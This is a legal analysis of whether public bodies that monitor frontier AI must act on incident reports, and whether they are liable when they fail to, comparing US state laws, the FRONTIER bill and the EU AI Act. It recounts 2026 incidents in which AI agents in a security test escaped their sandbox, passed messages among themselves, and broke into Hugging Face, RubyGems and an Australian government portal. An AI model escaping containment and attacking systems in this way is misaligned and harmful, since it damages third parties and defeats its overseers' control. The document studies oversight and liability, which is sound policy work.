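# Government Duties to Monitor Frontier AI and Act on Incident Reports, and Liability for Failing to Do So

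## What public monitoring of AI is, and what it means for a government to be liable

Public monitoring of AI means government bodies keeping watch over the companies that build the most capable AI systems. A body counts as a public monitor if it watches AI developers, receives their reports of dangerous incidents, or can act on those reports. California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) is one. State law requires developers to report critical safety incidents, and they send these reports to Cal OES through the channel described on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The European AI Office is another. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and seek fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. The Next Web put the unit responsible at 36 people. Both bodies deal mainly with frontier developers, the companies that train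 the most advanced general-purpose models, known as frontier models.

It is unsettled whether a public body that monitors AI must compensate people who are harmed because it did its job badly, and no court seems to have ruled on the question. The relevant law developed around police forces, building inspectors and financial regulators, so most conclusions about AI monitors are inferences from those fields. Events in the summer of 2026 provide some facts to consider.

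### The Hugging Face intrusion and two incidents like it

In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was running a security test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws on its own. The models worked as agents, using software tools to take long series of actions towards a set task. OpenAI ran them in a sandbox, a computing environment with no intended route to the open internet, and switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure their full capabilities.

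According to OpenAI's technical report, agents reached the public internet on 8 July through a flaw in a server that supplied them with software packages. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers and might have held solutions to the test. They ran code on 41 of its production server workers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. An unreleased research model did most of this, and a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, played a smaller part.

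Hugging Face detected the intruder itself. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company said that an autonomous agent system had carried out the entire attack, that it did not know which model the system used, and that it had reported the attack to law enforcement. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's own alarm flagged unusual activity on its internal systems on 19 July. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had left behind, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its response. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

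OpenAI had seen signs of trouble well before that. On 26 May agents got onto the internet through the package server, and around then an internal team noticed agents leaving each other messages and going online when they should not have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the package server. OpenAI took the server offline, patched what it had found and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, a day before the escape. The company now accepts that some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. Its account of those weeks mentions no report to any public body.

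The authorities learned of the intrusion piecemeal. Hugging Face contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible, according to Reuters' reporting, relayed in Engadget's *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days*. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) reported on 23 July that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's top technology adviser, had received a briefing on what OpenAI had disclosed. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) note in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI also disclosed the events to the European AI Office, and they consider the incident reportable under EU law. In California, an official of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under state law. The details came instead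 from OpenAI and from outside investigators to whom OpenAI had given access on limited terms, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

Two more incidents came to light in September. In one, OpenAI agents had flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with malicious uploads from 11 May, and the service had to stop taking new users for several days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*. Reuters' *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say* (2026) reports that outside researchers traced the attack to OpenAI four months later, and that the company then confirmed it. The researchers believed OpenAI had never told RubyGems. In *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that either OpenAI could not find the attack in its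 own logs or it found the attack and chose to keep quiet, and he considered both possibilities bad.

The other victim was the Australian government. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, 84 days after the first access, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

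### Three ways a public monitor can fail

A monitor can fail by not looking for evidence. For two months before the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's own logs contained evidence that its agents were getting past their controls, and a public body with access and enough skilled staff might have found it. The Australian breach went unnoticed for even longer. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that it "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. But it is hard to blame an agency for this, because looking costs money and requires legal access. A unit of 36 people cannot read everyone's logs, so somebody has to choose which ones it reads.

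A monitor can also fail to receive a report, or fail to pass it on. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses the Australian documents to reconstruct one such case almost hour by hour. OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42 on a Thursday morning in an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and opened the email on Friday afternoon, almost 36 hours after it arrived. The agency confirmed the flaw the following Tuesday, rated the incident "low" in impact, and only then told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency. On the afternoon of Saturday 19 September, nine days after the email arrived, someone in the minister's office texted the agency's security chief to ask whether he had involved the AI Safety Institute. He had not, because the agency had so far concentrated on checking and fixing the flaw. The institute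 and the Prime Minister's office heard about it later that day.

Services Australia was the victim of the hack, not a monitor of AI companies, so a lawsuit against it would differ from one against a monitor such as the European AI Office. But the same thing could easily happen to a report sent to a monitor, and a claimant would find it much easier to prove than a failure to look for problems, because emails carry time stamps.

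The remaining possibility is that a monitor knows enough and fails to act. None of the three incidents is a clear example. Services Australia left the portal online for four days after it opened the email, but it spent much of that time checking whether the report was true, and the minister responsible said that the inbox attracts hoaxes. OpenAI's decision of 27 June would be a closer example if a public agency had made it, because staff had received an alert and worked out roughly what was going on, yet let the run continue. Few public bodies can yet make that mistake, because few can stop a model. That may change under the AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the US House of Representatives proposed in July 2026. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown when a model takes risky actions that its developer did not intend, and the department could then be blamed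 for failing to order one.

### Duties, powers and negligence

It matters whether a statute says "shall" or "may", because "shall" imposes a duty on an agency, while "may" gives it a power it can choose not to use. California's reporting law, in the text that Counsel Stack reproduces, uses both. The Office of Emergency Services may send incident reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. When it does so, it shall "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. So the office breaks no duty under this provision if it keeps a report to itself, but it could break one if it forwards a report without strongly considering those risks.

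Breaking a statutory duty does not by itself entitle anyone to money. The usual route to compensation in common-law countries is a claim in negligence, where "duty" has a second and narrower meaning. Suppose a developer reports that one of its models has twice got out of its test environment, and the office that receives the report leaves it unread for six weeks. In the fifth week the model gets out again and disables a hospital's records system, and a patient dies after a nurse gives her the wrong drug. Her family would have to prove four things:

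1. **Duty:** the office owed a duty of care to her, or to a small enough group that included her, and not just to the public at large.
2. **Breach:** a reasonably careful office would have read the report sooner.
3. **Causation:** reading it would have led to some step that prevented her death.
4. **Damage:** she suffered a kind of harm that the law compensates.

Breach and damage look easy to prove in this example, but causation is harder. If the office has no power to halt a model and can only forward the report, the family must show that someone who received it would have acted in time.

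The real incidents raise the same difficulty. Services Australia could not have prevented a breach in June by handling an email differently in September; at most, its delay left the portal exposed for a few more days. The agents had finished with Hugging Face by 13 July, a week before OpenAI realized there was anything to report. A public monitor could have protected Hugging Face only if it had heard about the events of May and June. Damage might also be a problem, because the losses Hugging Face described were mostly the cost of rebuilding systems and replacing credentials, and courts in many countries are reluctant to compensate purely financial loss in negligence.

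When claims against public bodies fail, they usually fail on duty, mainly because of how the law treats omissions, which are failures to prevent harm that someone else caused. A stranger who watches a child drown in a pond commits no tort in England or in most of the United States, however easy the rescue would have been. The position changes if he pushed the child in, or if he told other bystanders that he was handling the rescue and they left. All three failures above appear to be omissions, because the developer's model does the harm and the monitor does not stop it. A claimant therefore looks for a reason the general rule should not apply. For instance, an agency that wrongly assured Hugging Face that its systems were clean would have made matters worse by its own act, because the company might otherwise have kept looking.

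### Getting the state into court

The hospital patient's family must first get past sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody can sue a government for damages without its consent. The US government partly consented in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, which allows claims over the negligence of federal employees, with some exceptions. The most important for monitors is the discretionary function exception, which bars claims over choices that involve judgment based on public policy. Each American state has its own rules on when people can sue it. Britain gave up most of the Crown's immunity in 1947, so disputes there are mostly about whether the government owed the claimant a duty.

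A court can order an agency to do what the law requires even when the agency is immune from damages. The Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how US federal agencies work, lets people sue for relief other than money, including an order to take action that an agency has unlawfully withheld. A claimant who wants an order need not prove that the agency's lapse has already caused an injury. She does need a sufficient stake in the matter and, as a rule, a definite duty to enforce, since a court will seldom tell an agency how to use a power that the legislature left to its judgment. An order can make an agency read the incident reports it receives, but it doesn't help the family of someone who has already died, for whom damages are the only useful remedy.

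### Why anyone would sue the state

In nearly every case of this kind, the developer is the main wrongdoer and the state is secondary. The developer built the model, chose to run it and controlled the conditions, while the state at worst failed to step in. According to Fortune (2026), liability for agents like those that attacked Hugging Face would likely fall on the company that created them. A victim who can identify and sue a solvent developer has little reason to sue the government as well.

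A victim may be unable to recover damages from the developer, whereas the state is easy to find and can always pay. The developer may not have enough money. California's law on frontier models defines a catastrophic risk by reference to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, and a small company could not pay for that. The developer could also be immune under some proposals, which would give companies a safe harbour from liability if they pass an approved audit. Or the victim may not know whom to sue. Hugging Face could not tell in its first announcement whether it was dealing with a hosted model or an open-weight one, which anybody can download and run, and RubyGems had no public answer for four months.

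Governments worry about being found even slightly at fault because in some places a court can make any one of several wrongdoers pay for the whole loss and leave it to recover the rest from the others. Where that rule applies to public bodies and the developer is bankrupt, a government monitor that was slightly at fault could end up paying for a disaster that others mostly caused.

There are four competing views of what the state should owe. The first is that public monitors should not pay damages for failing to prevent harm from AI, and should instead be held accountable through elections, official inquiries and court orders. The second is that damages should be available only when a public body breaks a specific duty, such as a statutory instruction to review a report. The third, based on human rights law, is that states have a positive obligation to protect people from dangerous AI, so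 failing to monitor at all can itself be a wrong. The fourth is that governments should rely on licensed private monitors, which are non-government bodies that audit or verify developers' models and safety practices, and that these monitors should be held responsible, more than the state, when monitoring fails.

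## What American law requires of public bodies that receive AI incident reports

Anyone seeking damages because an agency broke a specific duty has to find a law that imposes that duty. Three US state laws on frontier AI might impose such a duty. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, is already in force. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which legislators amended in March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). A federal law, the FRONTIER bill, has also been proposed, but Congress has not passed it.

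Four legislative texts mainly bind AI developers but also place duties on government agencies: section 22757.13 of California's Business and Professions Code (Counsel Stack's copy), the New York State Senate's *Section 1422. Reporting* (2026), the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The agencies' central duty is to review the reports that developers send. None of the texts requires an agency to investigate an incident, warn people who might be in danger, or intervene.

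| Law | Who receives reports | Deadline for developers | Must the agency review reports? | Must it investigate, warn others or act? | What must it publish or report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force) | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Developers' reports: yes. The public's: optional | No. It may pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or state agencies | A yearly anonymised summary for the legislature and governor, from 1 January 2027 |
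| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | An office within the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has reason to believe, that an incident occurred; 24 hours for imminent risk, as in California | Developers' reports: yes. The public's: optional | No. It may pass reports to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the Attorney General | A yearly anonymised summary for the governor and legislative leaders, from 1 January 2028; a public list of registered large developers |
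| Illinois, SB 315 (from 1 January 2027) | The state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe an incident occurred; 24 hours for imminent risk, as in California | Developers' reports: yes, by both bodies. The public's: optional | No. Either body may pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or state agencies | A yearly anonymised summary for the legislature and governor, by 1 January 2029; a public list of registered large developers |
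| FRONTIER bill (not enacted) | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe an incident occurred; 24 hours, to a law enforcement agency, for imminent risk | Developers' reports: yes. The public's: optional | No. The Commerce Secretary may issue emergency orders | A yearly anonymised summary for Congress and the president, by 1 January 2028; final emergency orders; a public list of registered large developers |

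### What a duty to review amounts to

California's Office of Emergency Services "shall review" the reports that developers submit and "may review" reports from the public. The other three texts use the same words. None of them defines "review" or sets a deadline for it. Presumably an official has to read and consider the report, but it is hard to infer much more from the word.

In the earlier example, a hospital patient's family blames an office that left a report unread for six weeks. The family could argue under any of these laws that the office broke its duty to review. The office would answer that it was going to read the report and that the legislature set no deadline. A court could well decide that "shall review" means within a reasonable time, since there is little point in making developers report within days if officials can take months. The judge would still have to decide what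 counts as reasonable without guidance from the statute. If the office had read and understood the report on the morning it arrived but taken no action, the patient would still have died, even though the office had done everything these provisions require.

The duty to review also leaves out reports from victims. A company that has not trained a frontier model counts as a member of the public, however much it knows about the incident. Hugging Face detected the July intrusion before OpenAI realised its agents were involved, yet any of these laws would allow an agency to leave a report from such a victim unopened. Legislators had some reason to make review optional. A public inbox attracts hoaxes, as the Australian minister pointed out, and a duty to review every message could overwhelm a small office. But they could have required a quick first look at each message, or given priority to reports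 from companies whose systems an agent had attacked.

A developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which may be a police force or a public safety agency. Under the three state laws, that authority need not be the office that receives ordinary reports, and under the federal bill it would be a law enforcement agency. The weak duty to review reports binds only the designated agencies. The reporting provisions do not specify what a police force must do with an urgent report, or require it to contact anyone who understands frontier models.

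An outsider would have trouble finding out that a report had gone unread. The yearly summaries cover only incidents that the agency has reviewed, so an unread report would be missing from the totals. The three states also exempt incident reports from their public records laws, so a journalist or an injured person would probably have to depend on a legislative hearing, a leak or document disclosure in a lawsuit.

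### Secrecy and sharing

The strictest duties these laws place on agencies concern confidentiality. California's office must take "all necessary precautions" to restrict reports about a developer's internal use of its models to staff with a specific need to know. Illinois puts the same duty on its emergency agency and its Attorney General. New York requires reasonable precautions, while the FRONTIER bill would protect every report submitted to the Under Secretary, not only those about internal use.

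Confidentiality makes sense because a report might describe a security hole that the developer has yet to close, and companies will write more candidly if they trust the office to keep a secret. But the trouble in the summer of 2026 started with internal use. Suppose OpenAI had told California in late June that agents in an internal test were getting out of their sandbox, and an official had wanted to alert companies that host AI models and datasets. Section 22757.13 lists who may receive a report from the office, and private companies are not on the list. The official could probably still have issued a general warning that left out the report's contents, because nothing in the section forbids one. But the law would not have required her to warn anyone, while it clearly would have required her to protect the report.

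New York's office has more discretion to share reports. It may send them to "other governmental entities", a phrase broad enough to cover another state's monitor and perhaps a foreign one. The statute suggests that the office weigh the severity of the incident and any continuing risk. The office must also consider sending reports to the state's Attorney General where appropriate, but it can meet that duty by considering it and deciding not to. Like California's, New York's list of recipients does not include a private company threatened by a runaway agent.

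These requirements fall some way short of what legislators expected reporting to achieve. In an analysis of SB 53 for the California State Assembly, committee staff wrote that the reporting system would ensure severe events were "tracked and addressed in a timely manner". In the text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, legislators likewise found that timely reports would let the government monitor effectively. The laws provide for tracking but leave agencies to decide whether to address what the reports reveal.

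### Which incidents developers must report

An agency can only review what reaches it, and in the three states not much has to. New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same way, and California's definition is in substance identical. It covers four kinds of event:

1. someone steals, alters or gets unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and death or bodily injury results;
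2. a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
3. a developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results;
4. a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The Hugging Face intrusion injured nobody and did nothing like a billion dollars of damage, so it could be reportable only under the law's deception provision. That would require showing that the agents deceived OpenAI, that the security test was not designed to elicit such behaviour, and that the episode revealed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. California's officials did not think the hack met the threshold, which is understandable given this wording. Because the law makes a loss of control reportable only after a death, it is badly suited to giving early warning.

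The FRONTIER bill drops the requirement of death or injury for stolen weights and loss of control. It does not define "loss of control", but agents breaking out of a sandbox and into another company's servers would seem to qualify. The events of 26 May, when agents first got onto the internet through the package server, arguably would have qualified too. If OpenAI had recognised them as a loss of control, a report would have been due by 29 May, about six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face.

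Reporting deadlines matter nearly as much as the definitions of reportable incidents. On 5 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken over its package server. Even if California's law had covered this discovery, the company could have waited until 20 July to report it, a week after the agents had finished with Hugging Face. With a 72-hour limit, the report would have been due on 8 July, the day the agents got out. A very alert agency would then have had a few days to do something useful, if it had the staff and the legal power.

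The reports can contain little detail. California requires its office to create a report form with four parts: the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. These parts do not include a list of victims, the developer's logs, or an account of what the developer has done to prevent a recurrence. A developer that learns more later "may" amend its report but does not have to.

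Section 22757.13 does not authorise California's office to demand logs, interview engineers or inspect a data centre. To learn more about an incident, the office would have to request the information voluntarily or rely on whatever general powers state agencies have. New York's office is better placed, because the RAISE Act lets it make rules and consider requiring further information after an incident. The FRONTIER bill would go further by letting the Under Secretary prescribe extra contents for incident reports and, for the very largest developers, order a new assessment after an incident. Neither New York's office nor the Under Secretary would have to use these powers.

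### Federal law now, and the emergency powers in the FRONTIER bill

No federal statute requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, so no federal agency has a statutory duty to review such reports. The most relevant federal body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the Commerce Department. It tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers. It has no statutory duty to collect or respond to incident reports, and someone complaining that it ignored a warning would have no reporting law to cite.

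The FRONTIER bill would change that if it passed. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026, and it went to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It will lapse if it is not enacted before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, although members could reintroduce it.

Under its provision on emergency orders, the Secretary of Commerce "may" suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model after finding that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could first issue a provisional order, lasting up to 45 days, on a preliminary determination, and could do so without notice to the developer if the danger were pressing enough. A final order would require written findings and last for 90 days, renewable on fresh findings. Breaking an order could cost a company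 $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could face up to ten years in prison.

The bill gives developers several ways to challenge the Secretary's orders. A company can demand a hearing within ten days of receiving a provisional order, and the Secretary must decide the matter within thirty days of the request. It can also apply for an order to be lifted and must get an answer within fourteen days. If the danger has passed, the Secretary "shall" lift the order. By contrast, people who might be harmed by a model have no procedure for requesting an order and no right to an explanation if the Secretary declines to issue one. A licensed private monitor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, but the bill does not expressly require the Secretary to do anything in response.

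Legislators may have thought this imbalance right. A shutdown order does immediate and obvious damage to a company, while its benefit is speculative, and a duty to issue orders might push a nervous official into stopping safe models. But another provision makes inaction by the Secretary more serious. The emergency procedure would be the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. If the Secretary hesitated, nobody else in the federal government could lawfully step in on that ground.

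The threshold for using the power would also be high, because the bill limits "catastrophic risk" to the same scale of harm as California's law does. An official reading about the ExploitGym runs in June probably would not have found such a risk imminent. So the Under Secretary might have received a report about the agents while the Secretary had no grounds for an order.

If enacted, the bill would largely cut off state agencies' supply of reports. It bars states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning incident reporting, catastrophic-risk transparency and outside auditing. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws this clause targets. The clause restricts what states can demand of developers, so California's office might keep its duty to review reports but lose the power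 to require them. State attorneys general could opt in to receive copies of the federal reports, but the bill would not require them to read the copies.

California could lose reports even without that clause. Its law allows the Office of Emergency Services to accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule instead of the state's, and the federal rule might not require developers to send the state anything. Illinois has a similar arrangement. New York avoids this problem by requiring developers who report under the federal rule to send the state a copy at the same time.

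### California's proposals after the summer of 2026

California has moved faster than the federal government since the hacks, but it has not yet changed its own agency's duties. On 18 September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered the Government Operations Agency and the Office of Emergency Services to recommend new safety measures by 16 November. The recommendations were to cover how to require outside evaluators and a means of shutting models down, and how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The order did not change what the Office of Emergency Services must do when it receives an incident report.

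The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommends giving the state the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). It also recommends cutting the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Under the 48-hour deadline, the report in the 5 July example would have been due the day before the agents escaped.

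Officials could use the shutdown power if there was compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays Anadolu Agency's reporting. Loss of control would therefore be a separate ground for an order, which it is not in the FRONTIER bill. An order would take effect immediately, and the developer could then challenge it in court. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the danger and lift it once the danger had passed.

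The Office of Emergency Services would have to investigate after each shutdown, draw lessons and update its safety guidance. Neither the laws in force nor the FRONTIER bill gives an agency a comparable duty to investigate. As described, though, the duty would arise only after a shutdown, so the office would not have to investigate if it read an alarming report and left the model running. This is unfortunate, because the public would most want an explanation if that decision proved mistaken.

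These are recommendations, and California has no such shutdown power today. According to CalMatters, legislators can propose bills once they return to Sacramento on 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them quickly on incident reporting and shutdown authority. In the week the recommendations came out, the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents, the sort of conduct that California's reporting law had not required anyone to report.

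### Whether the agencies can do the work

More duties are of limited use if an office cannot carry them out, and there is little public evidence about whether these offices can. California's first yearly summary of incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The summary should roughly indicate how many reports the Office of Emergency Services has reviewed, but it need not include how long the reviews took, how many reports remain unread or whether any staff could understand the technical details.

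The office mainly handles disasters such as fires and earthquakes, and its record there is an imperfect guide to how it will handle AI incident reports. In December 2026 the state auditor published a review of emergency alerts during the Eaton and Palisades fires. CBS News' *California audit finds gaps in emergency alerts during Eaton and Palisades fires* reports that four evacuation zones received no wireless alert of their evacuation orders. In fourteen more, the alert went out only when the fire was inside the zone or within half a mile of it. The auditor attributed the problems to human error, faulty software and grounded aircraft, among other things.

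Local agencies were responsible for sending those alerts, so it would be unfair to count the failures against the state office. The auditor recommended that the office use a second source to verify that local agencies had sent their alerts. A monitor that depends on developers to report their own incidents has much the same weakness, because California's AI law gives it no independent way to check what they report.

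New York and Illinois have at least arranged funding, through fees on large developers. New York will charge them a share of the cost of running its dedicated RAISE Act office, which will sit inside the state's financial regulator. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that large developers cannot operate in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying that charge. The fees should make it harder for either state to excuse ignoring a report by saying it could not afford someone to read it. Neither system has started, and it is unclear whether the fees will be enough to attract people who could otherwise work for the companies paying them.

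### What these laws say about the agencies' own liability

None of the four texts addresses whether an agency must pay compensation if it fails to review a report or act on it, so the answer will depend on general law. The texts do set out penalties for developers in some detail. In California, the Attorney General enforces the civil penalty, according to the bill text hosted by the law firm Sidley. The FRONTIER bill would also give licensed private monitors immunity from most lawsuits.

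The RAISE Act does not create a "private right of action associated with violations of this article", and the engrossed version of Illinois's bill has an equivalent clause. In practice, these clauses protect developers rather than the public bodies that receive reports. If a company reports an incident three weeks late, the Attorney General can seek a penalty, but a person whom the model injured cannot sue the company for breaking the reporting law. She can still sue it for negligence, because both states' texts preserve rights and remedies under other law.

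The same reasoning applies to the agency. Someone harmed after New York's office ignored a report would probably fail if they sued directly for breach of the duty to review, since the office's failure is arguably also a violation of the article. A negligence claim against the state would depend on the rules that New York, like California, applies to claims against public bodies, not on whether the RAISE Act creates a right to sue. The state might still cite the clause to argue that a legislature that would not let victims sue developers under the statute is unlikely to have wanted it to expose the office that reviews developers' reports to liability. That is a reasonable argument about legislative intent, but it falls well short of establishing immunity.

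New York's law could also bring the state into a case that began without it. One sentence provides that nothing in the act prevents a large developer from arguing that "another person, entity, or factor" was responsible for the harm. The act defines a "person" as a private individual or a non-governmental organisation but leaves "entity" undefined, so the term could plausibly include a government office. A developer facing a ruinous claim could therefore argue that it reported the danger on time and the state did nothing about it.

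## What European and other laws require of public bodies that oversee AI

Under the EU's AI Act, a national authority that receives a company's report of a serious incident involving a high-risk AI system must take appropriate measures within seven days. None of the American laws sets a deadline for public bodies. The EU deadline would not have helped Hugging Face, because reports about frontier models go to a different body under a different article, which imposes no duties on that body.

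### Two reporting tracks

The Act distinguishes a model, which is the trained network itself, from a system, which is a product built around a model, such as a chatbot or a tool that ranks job applicants. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) describes how the European Commission and the member states share enforcement. Broadly, the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and national market surveillance authorities, the kind of body that also checks toys and machinery, supervise most systems.

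Article 55 covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, those used in certain regulated products or in sensitive fields such as hiring and border control. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, sends some reports about high-risk systems to the AI Office instead.

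| Subject of the report | Who receives it | Deadline for the company | What the authority must then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general-purpose model with systemic risk (Article 55) | The AI Office and, "as appropriate", national authorities | "Without undue delay" | Nothing specified |
| A high-risk system (Article 73) | The market surveillance authority where the incident occurred | 15 days; 10 days for a death; 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Take appropriate measures within seven days; notify the Commission immediately |
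| A high-risk system built on the company's own general-purpose model, with some exceptions (Article 75) | The AI Office | As under Article 73 | Take appropriate measures within seven days; promptly inform the authority in the country where the company or its representative is based |

### The seven-day duty

The current text of Article 73, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 73* page, requires the national authority to "take appropriate measures" within seven days of receiving the report. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance* lists recalls, withdrawals and bans on sale among the possible measures. These come from Article 19 of the EU's general market surveillance regulation, which requires them only for products that present a serious risk and leaves the authority to assess that risk.

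So an authority that studied a report for five days and sensibly concluded that the risk was not serious would probably have done its duty, even if it left the product on sale. But if it left the report unopened for six weeks, like the office in the hospital example, it would have been in breach after the first week. A claimant could prove that breach from the dates alone, whereas in California she would first have to persuade a judge that "shall review" implies a time limit.

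Unlike California's office, national authorities must also pass reports on. They must notify the Commission immediately of any serious incident, whether or not they have acted on it. If the incident involves a breach of fundamental rights, they must also inform the national bodies that protect those rights, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* explains.

The same seven-day deadline applies to the AI Office when it receives a report about a high-risk system built on the company's own model. If such a system injures someone in Poland and the company's European base is in Dublin, the rule on passing these reports along requires the AI Office to tell the Irish authority but, somewhat oddly, not the Polish one.

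Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. The Digital Omnibus postponed only the first three sections of Chapter III, and Article 73 is in Chapter IX. But the postponed sections include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Those rules take effect on 2 December 2027 for systems used in sensitive fields and on 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. Until then, probably no system can legally be high-risk, so the seven-day duty, though in force, probably doesn't apply to any system. Even after those dates, the duty will generally not cover systems already on the market by then unless their design changes significantly.

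The legislators said they postponed the rules mainly because technical standards were late, as were some of the national authorities that were supposed to enforce the rules. The European Commission also missed its Article 73 deadline of 2 August 2025 for issuing guidance on reporting, and published a draft for comment on 26 September, according to its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025).

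### What the AI Office may do about a model

Article 55 does not require the AI Office to read or respond to a report about a model. It does not impose even a weak duty to review, like California's.

The AI Office has much stronger powers than any American agency that receives these reports. *Article 88* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models and requires it to entrust the work to the office. Nearly all the provisions that follow permit action without requiring it. The office may take action to monitor companies' compliance under *Article 89* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), and the Commission may request documents and information under *Article 91* (European Commission). If the answers are insufficient, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it may conduct its own evaluation of the model under *Article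 92* (European Commission). Under *Article 93* (European Commission), the Commission may, "where necessary and appropriate", request that a company reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability or withdraw it. A company that refuses may be fined.

The Commission can choose whether to use these powers even after its own experts warn it of a risk. The Act sets up a scientific panel, which can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. A majority of the panel must agree, and the office must provide a secure channel for the alert, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the Commission "may" use its powers to assess the matter after it informs a board of member-state representatives.

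The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, details the Commission's powers under the Act. When the Commission evaluates a model, it can demand the weights, the source code and access to the servers that host the model, up to the level of access the company's own employees have. In urgent cases it can also order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, but only if it makes a *prima facie* finding that the company has infringed the Act. Danger alone is not enough. Keeping a model off the market would have done little in July, when most of the damage came from a model that OpenAI had not released. The Commission might be able to order something better suited to an internal test, since the regulation gives the market ban only as an example, but it has not tried.

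The regulation also provides that documents sent to the Commission electronically count as received on the day the Commission sends an acknowledgement. Under a rule like that, the email that sat in Services Australia's inbox for almost 36 hours would not legally have arrived until somebody acknowledged it. The regulation covers evaluations and proceedings that could lead to fines, so it probably doesn't apply to a company's first incident report. Extending the rule to incident reports would be a bad idea, because an agency could then put off its own deadlines by not checking its inbox.

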